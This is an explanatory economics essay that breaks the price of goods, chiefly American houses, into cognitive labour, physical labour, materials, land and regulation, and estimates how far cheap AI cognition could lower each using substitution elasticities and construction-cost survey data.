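# Which costs cheap machine cognition can shrink and which stay bound by atoms and permits

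## The five kinds of cost and what counts as cognition

Artificial intelligence (AI) does a growing share of the work that people do at computers, from writing software to answering customers. Cheap cognition would mean AI doing most of that work at a small fraction of what a person costs. Goods that depend on the work should then become cheaper, though by widely varying amounts. A tax return is almost entirely desk work, while a house also needs lumber, carpenters, a plot and a permit. Healthcare, energy and computer chips likewise combine desk work with other inputs. Most published figures and most of the debate about these industries concern the United States.

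Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the optimistic case in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Moore's law is the pattern by which chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman asked readers to imagine everything, including housing and education, halving in price at that pace for decades. Ten halvings over twenty years would cut the price of a $400,000 house to about $390. He reasons that labour is the main cost at many levels of the supply chain, so machines that replace it lower the cost at every level. His example is a house that robots build "on land you already own", using solar power and materials they mine and refine on site. Such a house would cost roughly as much as renting the robots, which would be cheap if other robots had made them.

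In *Heretical thoughts on AI*, the economist Eli Dourado (2023) went through the economy sector by sector and doubted that AI would change much. He argued that land use policy is the biggest driver of housing costs in major cities. Energy projects face years of delay, public opposition and lawsuits. American transport has problems unrelated to digital technology, and medicine adopts new methods slowly and runs very expensive trials. Computers and the internet did little about any of this, and Dourado saw no reason why AI would do more. He wrote that stagnation would continue "no matter how good AI models get" unless people did the political work of changing the rules, so the models' progress since 2023 does not by itself refute him.

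Altman and Dourado disagree less than they seem to. Altman's robot-built house leaves out the plot and the permit, which are Dourado's subject, and his 2021 essay already proposed taxing land as one of the assets that would hold most of the wealth in an AI economy. In *Three Observations* (2025), he expected the price of many goods to fall dramatically, but thought the price of land might rise even more dramatically. Tangermann's *Sam Altman Says AI Will Cause Massive Deflation* reports that Altman predicted "massively deflationary pressure" in January 2026. According to Serious Insights' *Intelligence Too Cheap to Meter*, he made an exception for places where policy stands in the way, and gave building houses in San Francisco as an example. A few months earlier, a local candidate had suggested that OpenAI's foundation could build some housing in the city. Altman answered that "it takes $1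 million a unit", The Real Deal reported in *Building affordable housing too expensive for $130B OpenAI Foundation* (2025).

The remaining dispute is mostly about how much of a price covers things that AI makes cheap and how much covers the exceptions. Answering that requires breaking prices into their components.

### What a price pays for

Cognitive labour is paid work that a person could do through a computer, such as design, diagnosis, planning, paperwork and negotiation. An architect who sketches on paper still does cognitive labour, because the same work could be done through a computer. Physical labour is paid work that requires someone to be physically present, such as framing a wall or turning a patient in bed. *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an essay from the National Bureau of Economic Research, makes the same distinction, assigning cognitive tasks to AI alone and physical tasks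 to AI combined with advanced robots. Altman also used the distinction in a June 2021 tweet, predicting that AI would make work on computers cheaper sooner than physical work. The tweet is reproduced in Swipe File's *Sam Altman 2021 AI Prediction (it came true)* (2024).

Materials are the goods a producer builds in or uses up, such as lumber, steel, bandages and fuel, along with the wear on machines. Land is the site and its location. Nobody manufactures it, so better manufacturing can't make more of it. Regulation covers what a producer spends to obey rules and get permission.

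A price also includes finance and profit. A developer who borrows to build pays interest until the house sells, so a two-year project accrues more interest than the same project done in six months. Profit is whatever the buyer pays beyond all these costs, and it goes to the owners of the business.

### Regulation works through the other costs

Regulation differs from the other costs in this list, such as lumber or wages, because producers don't buy it directly. A rule costs money by making the producer use more of something else, or wait. Among Dourado's examples, a minimum crew rule for freight trains adds wages for physical labour, and years of permit review for a transmission line add lawyers' hours and interest.

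Invented figures for a house that sells for $400,000 make the overlap visible.

| Part of the price | Amount | Portion that exists because of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive labour | $60,000 | $20,000 (permit drawings, studies, applications) |
| Physical labour | $120,000 | $10,000 (building a second stairway) |
| Materials | $110,000 | $10,000 (lumber and concrete for the stairway) |
| Land | $80,000 | $15,000 (a larger plot than the buyer wanted) |
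| Finance and profit | $30,000 | $10,000 (interest during the review) |
| Total | $400,000 | $65,000 |

The $400,000 price of the house already includes the $65,000 cost of regulation, so adding regulation as a separate line would give a wrong total of $465,000. Cognitive labour makes up 15% of the price and rules about 16%, but together they don't make up 31%, because both figures include the same $20,000 of permit paperwork. Cheap machine cognition can directly reduce that $20,000. It can't reduce the cost of the concrete in the stairway, and it reduces the interest only if the review gets shorter.

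Even a careful table of this kind can miss the cost of a rule that stops something from being made. Supersonic flight over the United States had been illegal for fifty years when Dourado wrote, so there was no product whose costs could be listed. A limit on the number of homes in a district works in a similar way. It may add nothing to the cost of building any one house, but buyers bid up the price of the houses that exist, and the table then counts the cost of the rule as a cost of land.

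Another of Dourado's examples, estate agents' commissions, fits the scheme badly. In 2023, American agents still took nearly 6% of the sale price of most homes, or about $24,000 on the house above. Much of an agent's work is cognitive, and the internet should have made it cheaper long ago, but Dourado blames a cartel for keeping commissions high. If he is right, part of what buyers think of as payment for cognitive work is profit, and cheaper cognition alone would not remove it.

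### Four mixed cases

The definitions apply to tasks, and most jobs combine several tasks. An electrician tracing a fault reasons about where the break must be while opening panels and testing wires. The reasoning is cognitive and the rest is physical, but the customer cannot buy them separately because somebody has to be in the house with a meter. AI might still save money by guiding a less experienced worker through the search by phone. The saving would come from a lower hourly wage, with about the same number of hours on site.

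A surgeon does cognitive labour when reading scans and deciding whether to operate. The whole operation counts as physical labour, because the surgeon adjusts each movement to what the last one revealed, and it makes little sense to cost the judgement and the movement separately. However, some surgeons operate robotic arms from a console, which is work through a computer. Equipment can therefore move the boundary between cognitive and physical labour, but the hospital must buy the robot, and staff must still prepare the patient at the table.

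A building inspector compares the builder's work with what the code requires. This judgement is cognitive labour, since much of it could be done with a good camera and a video call. If local rules require a visit, the drive to the site and the walk around it are physical labour that exists because of a rule. They belong in the right-hand column of the table, and no improvement in AI can remove them while the rule stands.

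A builder's accounts list a steel beam entirely as materials, but its price also covers the steel mill's engineers, planners and sales staff, along with its furnace workers, ore and power. If a tenth of the mill's revenue goes to salaried desk work, a $1,000 beam contains $100 of cognitive labour that the builder's accounts do not show. The mine and the power company also employ engineers. Altman's argument relies heavily on this chain, and he is right that any material's cost can be traced back to labour, payments for land and minerals, and profit. But much of that labour is physical, at the furnace or in the mine. An analyst who traces a house's materials back will find a larger cognitive share of its cost than one who stops at the builder's invoices, so two honest estimates can differ for this reason alone.

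### What AI work costs in 2026 and what agents can do

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Claude Fable 5.2, the leading model that Anthropic released in November 2026, costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Writing the text of a 10,000-word report therefore costs a little over 50 cents. An agent, a model that works through a long task on its own, costs much more to run because it repeatedly rereads its files and notes. Anthropic cut the charge for this rereading by 75% in September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

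How fast these prices fall depends on what one holds constant. Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that the price of a token fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, an average of a little under threefold a year, though flagship models showed no clear downward trend. For a fixed level of performance, the fall is steeper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) put it at five to ten times a year, and Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier found anything from 9 to 900 times a year depending on the test. These findings are consistent because companies keep the price of their best model roughly steady while improving it, and the previous year's ability becomes cheap. Whether measured per token or at fixed performance, the price of cognition is falling far faster than the halving every two years that Altman imagined for everything else.

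To gauge AI ability, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs for it. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest measured horizon for software tasks rose from about five hours to about twelve in early 2026. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models finish work that takes a person about a week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026)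 found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation, while plausible errors in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Results from software may overstate what AI can do in other fields. Oettl (2026) points out in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* that a program can be tested inside a computer thousands of times, whereas a drug or a chip has to go through physical processes before anyone knows whether it works. Agents also do worse on tasks where nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

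The philosopher Toby Ord complained in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that charts of task length leave out what agents cost. METR has since tried to measure this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Its method, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is to find the budget above which people deliver more improvement per dollar than an agent does. Human contributors spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, on an assumed wage of $150 an hour. Each of the six models tested was the better buy only up to a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. None of them belonged to the newest generation, so the result probably understates what agents can do now. At the same wage, a forty-hour week costs $6,000, which would buy 150 million tokens of output from Fable 5.2. An agent could therefore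 fail and retry many times on a week-long software task with a checkable result and still come out cheaper, though cheap cognition for open-ended work is still a forecast.

### Relative price, cost share and bottleneck

In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen warned of a world in which a wall-sized television costs $100 and a four-year degree costs $1 million (quoted in Fortune, 2023). One degree would then cost as much as 10,000 televisions. That ratio is a relative price, the price of one thing measured against the prices of others. The relative price of a degree can rise while colleges teach exactly as before, simply because televisions got cheaper. The economist William Baumol's argument about "cost disease" begins with this effect. A relative price also differs from affordability, which depends on wages. If wages rose twentyfold, the million-dollar degree would be easier to afford than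 a $100,000 degree is today. Altman's talk of deflation concerns prices in dollars. If every price and every wage halved together, relative prices would stay the same and nobody could buy more than before.

A cost share is the fraction of a product's price that pays for one input. Cognitive labour's share is 15% in the invented house, so making it free would cut the price by at most 15% if nothing else changed.

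A bottleneck is the input or step that limits output at a given moment, and it may be only a small share of total cost. *AI doesn't end scarcity. It relocates it* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) describes a logistics platform that prices every route in milliseconds while the trucks wait in line at a single loading dock. The dock may account for very little of the cost of shipping, but better routing moves no extra freight until somebody widens the dock. Similarly, a permit with a fee of a few hundred dollars can delay the construction of an apartment block.

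AI has its own bottlenecks. Candelon and colleagues name grid connections, gas turbines and electrical transformers. Their article is an opinion piece, and two of the three work at a private equity firm, but Altman's plans also suggest that AI faces such constraints. At an infrastructure summit in March 2026, he said that OpenAI wanted to make intelligence "too cheap to meter". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, reports that the company has partnered with the North American building trades unions because its data centres need more skilled construction workers.

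## How far a price falls when its cognitive part becomes free

The 15% cut in the price of the hypothetical $400,000 house rests on the assumption that the builder would keep using every other input exactly as before. Economists call this fixed proportions. The house takes set amounts of design time, carpentry time and lumber. Under this assumption, if cognition makes up a share s of a product's cost and becomes free, the cost falls by s.

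A builder with free engineering would probably build a slightly different house. An engineer may specify one heavy beam for a whole floor because calculating the right size for each position would cost more than the steel it saved. If the calculation is free, the engineer can size each beam separately, and the builder buys less steel. Better scheduling can also save carpenters' hours. The price then falls by more than 15%, and how much more depends on how easily thinking replaces the other inputs.

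The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, producers use about σ% more of it relative to the other. At σ = 0, the proportions never change. At σ = 0.3, halving the relative price of design leads the builder to use about 23% more design per hour of carpentry. Whenever σ is below 1, each input stays essential, and producers spend a smaller share of their budget on an input as it gets cheaper, because they don't buy enough more of it to make up for the lower price.

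### The unit-cost formula

Suppose that σ is constant and below 1, and that the prices of all other inputs stay where they are. Let p be the price of cognition, q the price of everything else, and c the lowest possible cost of making one unit. Then

c^(1−σ) = a·p^(1−σ) + b·q^(1−σ)

where a and b describe the technology. The first term on the right, divided by the left-hand side, equals cognition's share of the cost, s. The second term must therefore equal (1−s)·c^(1−σ). Now let p fall to zero. Because σ is below 1, the exponent 1−σ is positive, so the first term vanishes and leaves

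(new c)^(1−σ) = (1−s)·c^(1−σ)

Raising both sides to the power 1/(1−σ) gives the new cost:

new c = (1−s)^(1/(1−σ)) · c

At σ = 0 the exponent is 1, which is the fixed-proportions case again. The table shows how far unit cost falls at other values of σ.

| Cognition's share of cost | Fall at σ = 0 | Fall at σ = 0.3 | Fall at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 14% | 19% |
| 33% (one third) | 33% | 44% | 56% |
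| 60% | 60% | 73% | 84% |

In the middle cell, 33 of the 44 percentage points of the price fall come from no longer paying for cognition, and the other 11 come from using about 16% less of everything else per unit. With σ = 0.3, the price of the house, which has a 15% cognitive share, falls 21% to about $317,000.

Altman's ten halvings would cut a price by 99.9%. Even at σ = 0.5, free cognition could do that alone only if cognition made up about 97% of the product's cost, which is why his argument also depends on robots.

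Cognition will also never be quite free. If it makes up one third of unit cost and its price falls by 90%, unit cost at σ = 0.3 falls by 36%, compared with 44% if cognition were free. The 90% cut therefore delivers most of the possible saving, and further cuts in the price of AI add little.

### The same calculation for a whole economy

Two Stanford economists, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, asked how much total output would grow if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks. They model the economy as a large set of tasks with σ below 1, so that every task is a potential weak link, one that limits total output however well all the other tasks go. If the tasks that machines take over account for a share s of GDP, output rises by the factor

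(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% at σ = 0.3. Labour income is about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of it pays for tasks a remote worker could do on a computer. Making all of this cognitive work, a third of the economy, infinitely productive would add only 18% to GDP at σ = 0.3 (19% without their rounding).

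The gain is very sensitive to σ. With the same third of GDP, it is 14% at σ = 0.25, 50% at σ = 0.5, 238% at σ = 0.75 and infinite at σ = 1.

### Is σ really as low as 0.3?

Jones and Tonetti rely first on *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from 121 studies. The simple average was 0.9. Researchers are more likely to publish large, statistically significant results, and correcting for this lowered the average to 0.5. Gechert and colleagues then gave more weight to the methods they thought best, which lowered it to 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval extending up to 0.6. They concede that the choice of best methods is subjective.

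σ measures substitution between tasks, which differs from substitution between capital and labour. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them in the tasks machines already do and also give them new tasks. Estimates of capital–labour substitution include both responses, so Jones and Tonetti treat them as an upper bound on σ.

Their other evidence comes from computers. A chip today holds some 50 million times more transistors than one from the 1970s, and the price of computing has collapsed. If σ were above 1, computers should have taken a growing share of income. The share rose in the late 1990s, from around 3.7% to 4.3%, but has since fallen to 3.0%. That fits a σ below 1, although the rise in the 1990s suggests new uses can outweigh falling prices for a while.

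Neither piece of evidence measures how well cognitive work replaces physical work, which is what the 18% depends on. If the meta-analysis is used as a guide anyway, its upper limit of 0.6 would turn 18% into 84%. Jones has since moved toward a lower elasticity. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's latest essay, reports Jones's calculation that replacing half of all inputs would raise GDP by 19%. The formula gives that result at σ = 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) also quotes from the work with Tonetti. The result is close to the earlier 18% because the lower elasticity almost exactly offsets the larger share of inputs.

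Matthew Barnett reached far larger numbers in Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*. He had a language model sort the job tasks in a US government database and found that people could do about 34% of them remotely, close to Jones and Tonetti's one-third. But he considered values of σ from 0.5 to 10 and thought the high end more likely. In the optimistic case, the economy grows more than tenfold.

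Barnett's main evidence comes from the pandemic. Roughly a third of American workers switched to working from home in 2020, yet GDP fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, partly because millions of people stopped working. He infers that remote work can replace a good deal of in-person work. He also points to studies of skilled and unskilled labour, which mostly find elasticities between 1 and 3, but that comparison is contested. *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2021) found that methods that ignore the possibility of cause and effect running both ways produce systematically higher values.

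*Comment on Barnett (2025)* identifies a more basic weakness in the pandemic evidence. The tasks that moved online in 2020 were the easiest to move, so their success is weak evidence about bricklaying. Government stimulus also held up output. The paper also makes the theoretical objection that an elasticity describes small changes from where the economy is now, and can fall sharply when one input grows a thousandfold. In one example, an economy consists of accountants and bricklayers, each using some remote and some in-person work. Customers readily switch between the two trades, but neither trade can replace one kind of work with the other. The economy's overall elasticity starts at about 10 but drops below 1 as remote work multiplies, and output never gets much beyond 2.3 times its starting level.

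The objection is persuasive because no amount of accounting can replace bricklaying. If σ stayed above 1 however cheap cognition became, unlimited thinking could produce unlimited houses with a fixed supply of builders. Barnett's high values may describe the early stages of automation, but a value below 1 is the safer assumption for the final stage.

### Where the freed workers go

The 18% also assumes that the people who used to do the cognitive work, a third of all work in the economy, add nothing elsewhere after machines replace them. Jones and Tonetti divide tasks into those that machines take over and those that they leave alone. Because σ is below 1, total output depends only on the second group once the first group's output is infinite. Jones and Tonetti keep the second group's output unchanged, "assuming no other changes", so nurses and electricians produce exactly what they did before.

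Suppose instead that all of them move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there. Those tasks used a fraction 1−s of the economy's labour and capital and now get all of it, so their output rises by the factor 1/(1−s), here 1.5. Multiplying 1.19 by 1.5 gives about 1.78, a gain of 78%. Jones and Tonetti do not give this figure, which comes from adding an assumption to their formula. The factor of 1.78 is also the reciprocal of the unit-cost formula's result, since if a unit costs 56% of what it did, the same resources make 1.78 times as many.

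The added assumption is generous. A tax lawyer can't rewire a building without years of training. Also, s measures pay, so it counts a well-paid lawyer as several electricians' assistants. Barnett cites an earlier study in which the 37% of US jobs that people could do from home earned 46% of all wages, so those jobs pay about 45% more on average than the rest. If everyone in them moved to the other jobs and produced only what the lower wage suggests, the 78% would shrink to about 60%. If they were half as productive as their old pay implies, it would be 49%.

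In his cautious case, Barnett sets σ at 0.5 and lets about half of the displaced workers move, and GDP roughly doubles. The formula gives a similar gain of about 91% under those assumptions, but 52% if nobody moves, so a large part of his result comes from the workers who move.

Jones and Tonetti assume that either a person or a machine does each task, but *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) suggests that people and machines may do the bottleneck tasks together, as when AI guides an inexperienced electrician through a fault. The output of the second group would then rise even if nobody changed jobs.

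The unit-cost formula holds carpenters' wages fixed, which is reasonable when one builder adopts AI. But if every industry adopts it at once and few office workers can retrain as carpenters, competition for carpenters may raise their wages, and the price of a house would then fall by less than the table shows.

### Cognition hidden in purchased inputs

The 15% share leaves out the desk work behind the house's materials, such as the steel beam. To find the full share, one has to trace the purchases back. Suppose that for every $100 of sales, materials firms spend $10 on their own desk workers, $30 on goods from other materials firms and $10 on services such as accounting. Services firms spend $50 of every $100 on desk workers and $10 on materials. The rest goes on physical labour, land and other inputs without any cognition in them. If m and v are the full cognitive shares of materials and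 services, then

m = 0.10 + 0.30m + 0.10v

v = 0.50 + 0.10m

The solution is m = 22% and v = 52%. Materials make up $110,000 of the invented house, so they contain about $24,000 of cognitive labour, on top of the $60,000 the builder pays for directly. Counting both raises cognition's share of the price from 15% to 21%. If σ is the same at every stage, the unit-cost formula still works with this traced share. At σ = 0.3, the house becomes 29% cheaper instead of 21%.

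Jones and Tonetti's third needs no such adjustment, because it counts the pay of cognitive workers wherever they are employed. Under Hulten's theorem, which economists often use for whole industries, a small productivity gain in one industry raises the economy's productivity in proportion to that industry's sales divided by GDP. Sales to other firms count, so the measure includes indirect uses.

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2017) shows that the theorem breaks down for large changes. Walmart and electricity production each have sales of around 4% of GDP, but nobody thinks losing Walmart would do as much damage as losing electricity. When industries depend on one another's products, sales shares understate the harm from bad shocks and overstate the benefit from good ones. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that this dependence nearly tripled the effect of the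 1970s oil shocks on world output, from 0.23% to 0.61%. Cheap cognition would be a very large good shock, so sales shares alone would probably overstate its benefit.

### When a lower cost does not reach the buyer

So far we have assumed that any fall in cost lowers the price by the same amount. This happens when rivals undercut any seller who keeps the saving. A seller without close rivals can keep some of it. The fraction that reaches the buyer is called pass-through.

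Suppose only one company sells a device. It would sell none at $100, and each dollar off the price brings in one more customer. If the device costs $40 to make, the company earns the most by charging $70. If cheap cognition cuts the cost to $20, the most profitable price is $60, so the buyer gets $10 of the $20 saving, a pass-through of 50%. At that rate, a $60,000 saving on the house would lower its price by only 7.5%.

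Market power does not always have this effect. A seller whose most profitable price is always one and a half times cost will cut the price by $30 when the cost falls by $20. Pass-through depends on how customers respond to the price, so a high profit margin alone, notably a chipmaker's, does not show how much of a saving buyers will get.

Scarcity can keep a price from falling at all when costs fall. Suppose an airline flies a full plane from an airport that has no spare landing slots. Passengers pay $300 a seat, and each seat costs the airline $200. If AI does the airline's planning and customer service and cuts the cost to $180, the airline has no reason to lower the fare, because the plane is already full and no rival can add a flight. The fare stays at $300, and the airline keeps another $20 per seat. Scarce land has a similar effect in a city that restricts building.

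The fare would fall if cheap cognition loosened the limit on flights, for example by helping controllers safely fit more of them onto the same runway. It could then drop by more than cognition's share of the cost, because passengers would no longer pay extra for a scarce flight. Whether AI can loosen the limit depends on what causes the shortage, which can't be worked out from cognition's share of the cost.

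### Products that nobody buys yet

All these calculations start from what people buy today. Someone who needs a lawyer but can't afford one spends nothing on legal advice, so their need isn't counted in any cost share. If advice becomes nearly free, such people may benefit more than existing clients save. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* argues more generally that lower costs attract more customers to services, and that better service may bring in people who previously went without.

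Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed set of tasks that people have always done in some form. Tilling the soil is one task, whether a farmer uses an ox or a satellite-guided tractor. A fixed set of tasks easily accommodates new methods but not wholly new products, which Jones and Tonetti leave to future research.

Prices can also miss improvements in quality. A hospital that uses free cognition to catch more errors may charge as much as before, but its patients will be better off. Conversable Economist suggests that health gains from AI-based research could matter more to people than the research's effect on economic growth. A treatment that does not exist yet has no price today, so there is no cost share from which to calculate a saving.

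## Materials, labour and design in the cost of a house

The physical cost of production is the cost of putting up a structure once the builder has the land and permission to build. It covers materials, site labour and the planning behind both. For new American houses, the most detailed public breakdown comes from a survey that the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), a trade association, repeats every two or three years. In *Cost of Constructing a Home-2024*, Lynch (2025) reports that the average house in the 2024 survey sold for $665,298. Construction accounted for 64.4% of the price, the finished lot (a plot ready to build on) for 13.7%, the builder's profit for 11.0%, overhead for 5.7%, sales commission for 2.8%, finance for 1.5% and marketing for 0.8%.

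The construction figure of $428,215 is close to the physical cost of production, though it includes about $20,000 in fees for permits, local infrastructure, water and sewers. Architects and engineers receive $6,480, or 1.5% of the construction cost and 1% of the price of the house.

These numbers come from the 41 builders who sent usable answers, out of 4,000 that NAHB emailed. Each builder counts equally, however many houses it builds, so small firms with expensive houses strongly affect the average. New houses sold for an average of $499,500 in January 2026, a quarter less than the survey average, according to NAHB's *Regulatory Costs Jump 40% in Five Years* (2026). The shares also change from one survey to the next, partly because different builders answer. In 2022, for example, the lot was 17.8% of the price. Design has been steadier, at 1.2% to 1.6% of construction cost in every survey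 since 2013. NAHB is collecting data for a 2026 edition, according to a reply to a reader under NAHB's *Cost of Constructing a Home in 2024*.

### How much of the price is cognitive labour

Overhead, marketing, commission and design in the survey together cost $69,316, or about 10% of the price. If all of this were cognitive labour that AI did for free, and the builder changed nothing else, the house would sell for about $596,000. At σ = 0.3, the unit-cost formula gives a fall of nearly 15%, to about $569,000.

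The 10% includes some overhead that isn't desk work, such as office rent and insurance, but leaves out the desk work behind the labour and materials that the builder buys. To estimate that work, we first need to divide construction cost between labour and materials. Potter (2025), in *Labor Productivity in Construction*, attributes about half to labour and half to materials and components. Excluding the fees and the cost of architects, each half is about $200,700.

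Little of the labour half goes to the builder's own staff. Two-thirds of single-family builders subcontract more than 75% of the construction work (Emrath, *National Impact of Home Building and Remodeling*, 2020), and each subcontractor has to pay for its own estimating, scheduling and bookkeeping. Potter cites modern estimates that 100 square feet of house takes about 86.5 hours of labour. At that rate, the survey's average house, at 2,647 square feet, would take some 2,300 hours, and the builder would be paying about $88 an hour. The median construction worker earned $61,370 in 2025, or about $30 an hour (NAHB, *Highest Paid Occupations in Construction in 2025*, 2026). The difference has to cover payroll taxes, insurance, vehicles, tools and profit as well as desk work.

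Nobody seems to have measured the desk work separately. At home-building firms, desk occupations earned about half of all pay in May 2023, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. But subcontractors employ most of the crews, so the desk share must be lower when their pay is included. The table assumes 20%. For materials, it uses the 22% from the invented supply chain in the previous section.

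| Part of the price | Amount | Share of price | Cognitive labour in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site labour, including subcontractors' costs | $200,700 | 30.2% | $40,100 |
| Materials | $200,700 | 30.2% | $44,200 |
| Finished lot | $91,100 | 13.7% | not counted |
| Builder's profit | $73,000 | 11.0% | none |
| Overhead | $38,200 | 5.7% | $38,200 |
| Permit and other fees | $20,300 | 3.0% | not counted |
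| Sales commission | $19,000 | 2.8% | $19,000 |
| Finance | $10,200 | 1.5% | none |
| Architecture and engineering | $6,500 | 1.0% | $6,500 |
| Marketing | $5,600 | 0.8% | $5,600 |
| Total | $665,300 | 100% | $153,600 |

Counting the hidden desk work more than doubles cognition's share, from 10% to 23%. If both assumed percentages were 10%, the share would be 16%, and if both were 30%, it would be 29%. In each case, most of the cognitive labour in a house is administration and selling, spread over dozens of firms. Builders told NAHB in July 2026 that the cost of materials for the same house had risen by a median of 6.7% in a year (NAHB's *Cost of Materials Rises, Especially for Smaller Builders* (2026)). That would add about $13,400 to the materials bill here, more than twice the architects' and engineers' fees.

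With cognition at 23% of the price, making it free lowers the price to about $512,000 if inputs are used in fixed proportions. At σ = 0.3, the price falls 31%, to about $457,000. The extra $54,000 saving comes from using less of everything else, and the formula assumes that better thinking can also shrink land, fees, interest and profit. If those stay the same, builders would have to plan well enough to save the whole $54,000, or about 17%, from the $317,000 that pays for physical labour and the non-cognitive part of materials.

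Lower building costs may not lower house prices. Potter and Syverson (2025) found in *Building Costs and House Prices* that building costs have never explained much of the movement in American house prices, and have explained even less in recent decades. Where land is scarce, its owner can capture the saving by charging more for the land.

### Why building has not become more efficient

*The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022) reports that value added per construction worker, the value of output minus purchased inputs, was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, also fell. Manufacturing output per worker has grown more than ninefold since 1950. If builders could easily save a sixth of their labour and materials, one would expect some sign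 of it in construction productivity over the past half-century, when computers and design software became cheap.

The size of the decline in construction productivity depends on the price index used. To compare output across years, statisticians divide spending by an index of construction prices. Since 1970 that index has risen by about 5.5% a year, against 3.4% for prices in general. If the construction index overstates inflation, the resulting figures understate output. If statisticians use the general index instead, construction productivity grows almost as fast as productivity in the whole economy.

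Goolsbee and Syverson therefore counted houses, which need no price index. Builders completed 2.63 single-family houses per employee per year in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. The houses were also getting bigger, so floor area per employee rose by about 0.5% a year, a quarter as fast as productivity in the economy. Potter's figures for hours also show little change. According to a government study, 100 square feet took 85 hours to build in 1962, almost the same as today, though a modern house has more bathrooms and better insulation and must withstand stronger winds. The evidence for stagnation is much better than the evidence for a 40% collapse.

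Construction firms' capital grew 7.8-fold between 1950 and 2020, slightly more than capital in the economy as a whole, so a lack of equipment doesn't explain the fall in their productivity. Software and research capital is more relevant to AI. The national accounts record none of it in construction before 1970, when productivity was still rising. Afterwards construction firms accumulated it faster than the rest of the economy, and their productivity fell. This suggests that digital tools may not transform building, but it isn't conclusive, because the sector started from nothing. In 2020 software and research still made up only 4.0% of its capital, against 7.4% in the economy, so builders may have invested too little for any effect to show.

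D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2023), in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, extend the count of houses per worker back to 1900. Houses per worker stayed flat until the mid-1930s, rose steeply until about 1970 and then dropped. Each employee of a general contractor built about 0.96 homes a year in 1939 and about 0.98 in 2022. Over roughly the same period, output per car worker rose from about five cars to 25. But between 1935 and 1970, houses per worker often grew faster than cars per worker, so the nature of houses does not rule out productivity growth.

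They attribute this to land-use rules that keep building firms small. Local boards are more likely to reject a large project than a small one, so developers propose small ones. A builder can supervise two projects of a hundred houses more easily than a hundred projects of two, so small projects lead to small firms. A small firm has little reason to invest in better methods, because it can spread the expense over only a few houses. In the 1960s, the biggest builders put up thousands of houses on single tracts of more than 5,000 acres. Today two-fifths of the people who build new single-family houses work in firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2% in manufacturing.

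Firms with at least 500 employees build four times as many homes per employee as firms with fewer than 20. D'Amico and colleagues calculate that if size causes half of this difference, home building would be about 60% more productive with manufacturing's mix of firm sizes. Several things suggest a smaller effect. Good builders grow, so size is partly a result of productivity. Large firms may also subcontract more of the work, which raises homes per employee because the subcontractors' crews are not on their payroll. And in the paper's comparison of places, an increase in regulation about as large as the gap between Atlanta and San Francisco is associated with only about 5% less revenue per construction employee. Goolsbee and Syverson note that the United States is not alone, since construction productivity fell in 16 of 29 countries between 1996 and 2019. American rules can therefore explain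 only part of the decline, unless other countries have similar ones.

Still, cheap machine cognition might reduce one obstacle identified by the theory. A builder with many scattered sites loses track of costs because nobody has time to watch them all. Software agents could check deliveries, invoices and progress photographs from a hundred sites every day. The agents would not give a small project the repetition of a large one, because the crew would still have to move to another site after two houses.

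### What better planning could save

House builders work from sparse drawings, and Potter describes how subcontractors who barely coordinate fill in the gaps from habit and experience. This is cheap, but it makes new methods expensive to try, since they need extra design work and training and can push a project far over budget. Sites differ in slope, soil and climate, and the country has around 20,000 permitting jurisdictions, so a design that works in one place often needs changes in the next.

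AI could supply complete drawings for every house at almost no cost. It could also test hundreds of layouts, price each one and check it against the local code. The direct saving on estimating would be small, because cost estimators earn less than 2% of the pay at home-building firms. Construction managers earn about 10%, but part of their work is walking around the site, which someone would still have to do. Any larger gain has to come from using fewer materials and fewer hours of physical work.

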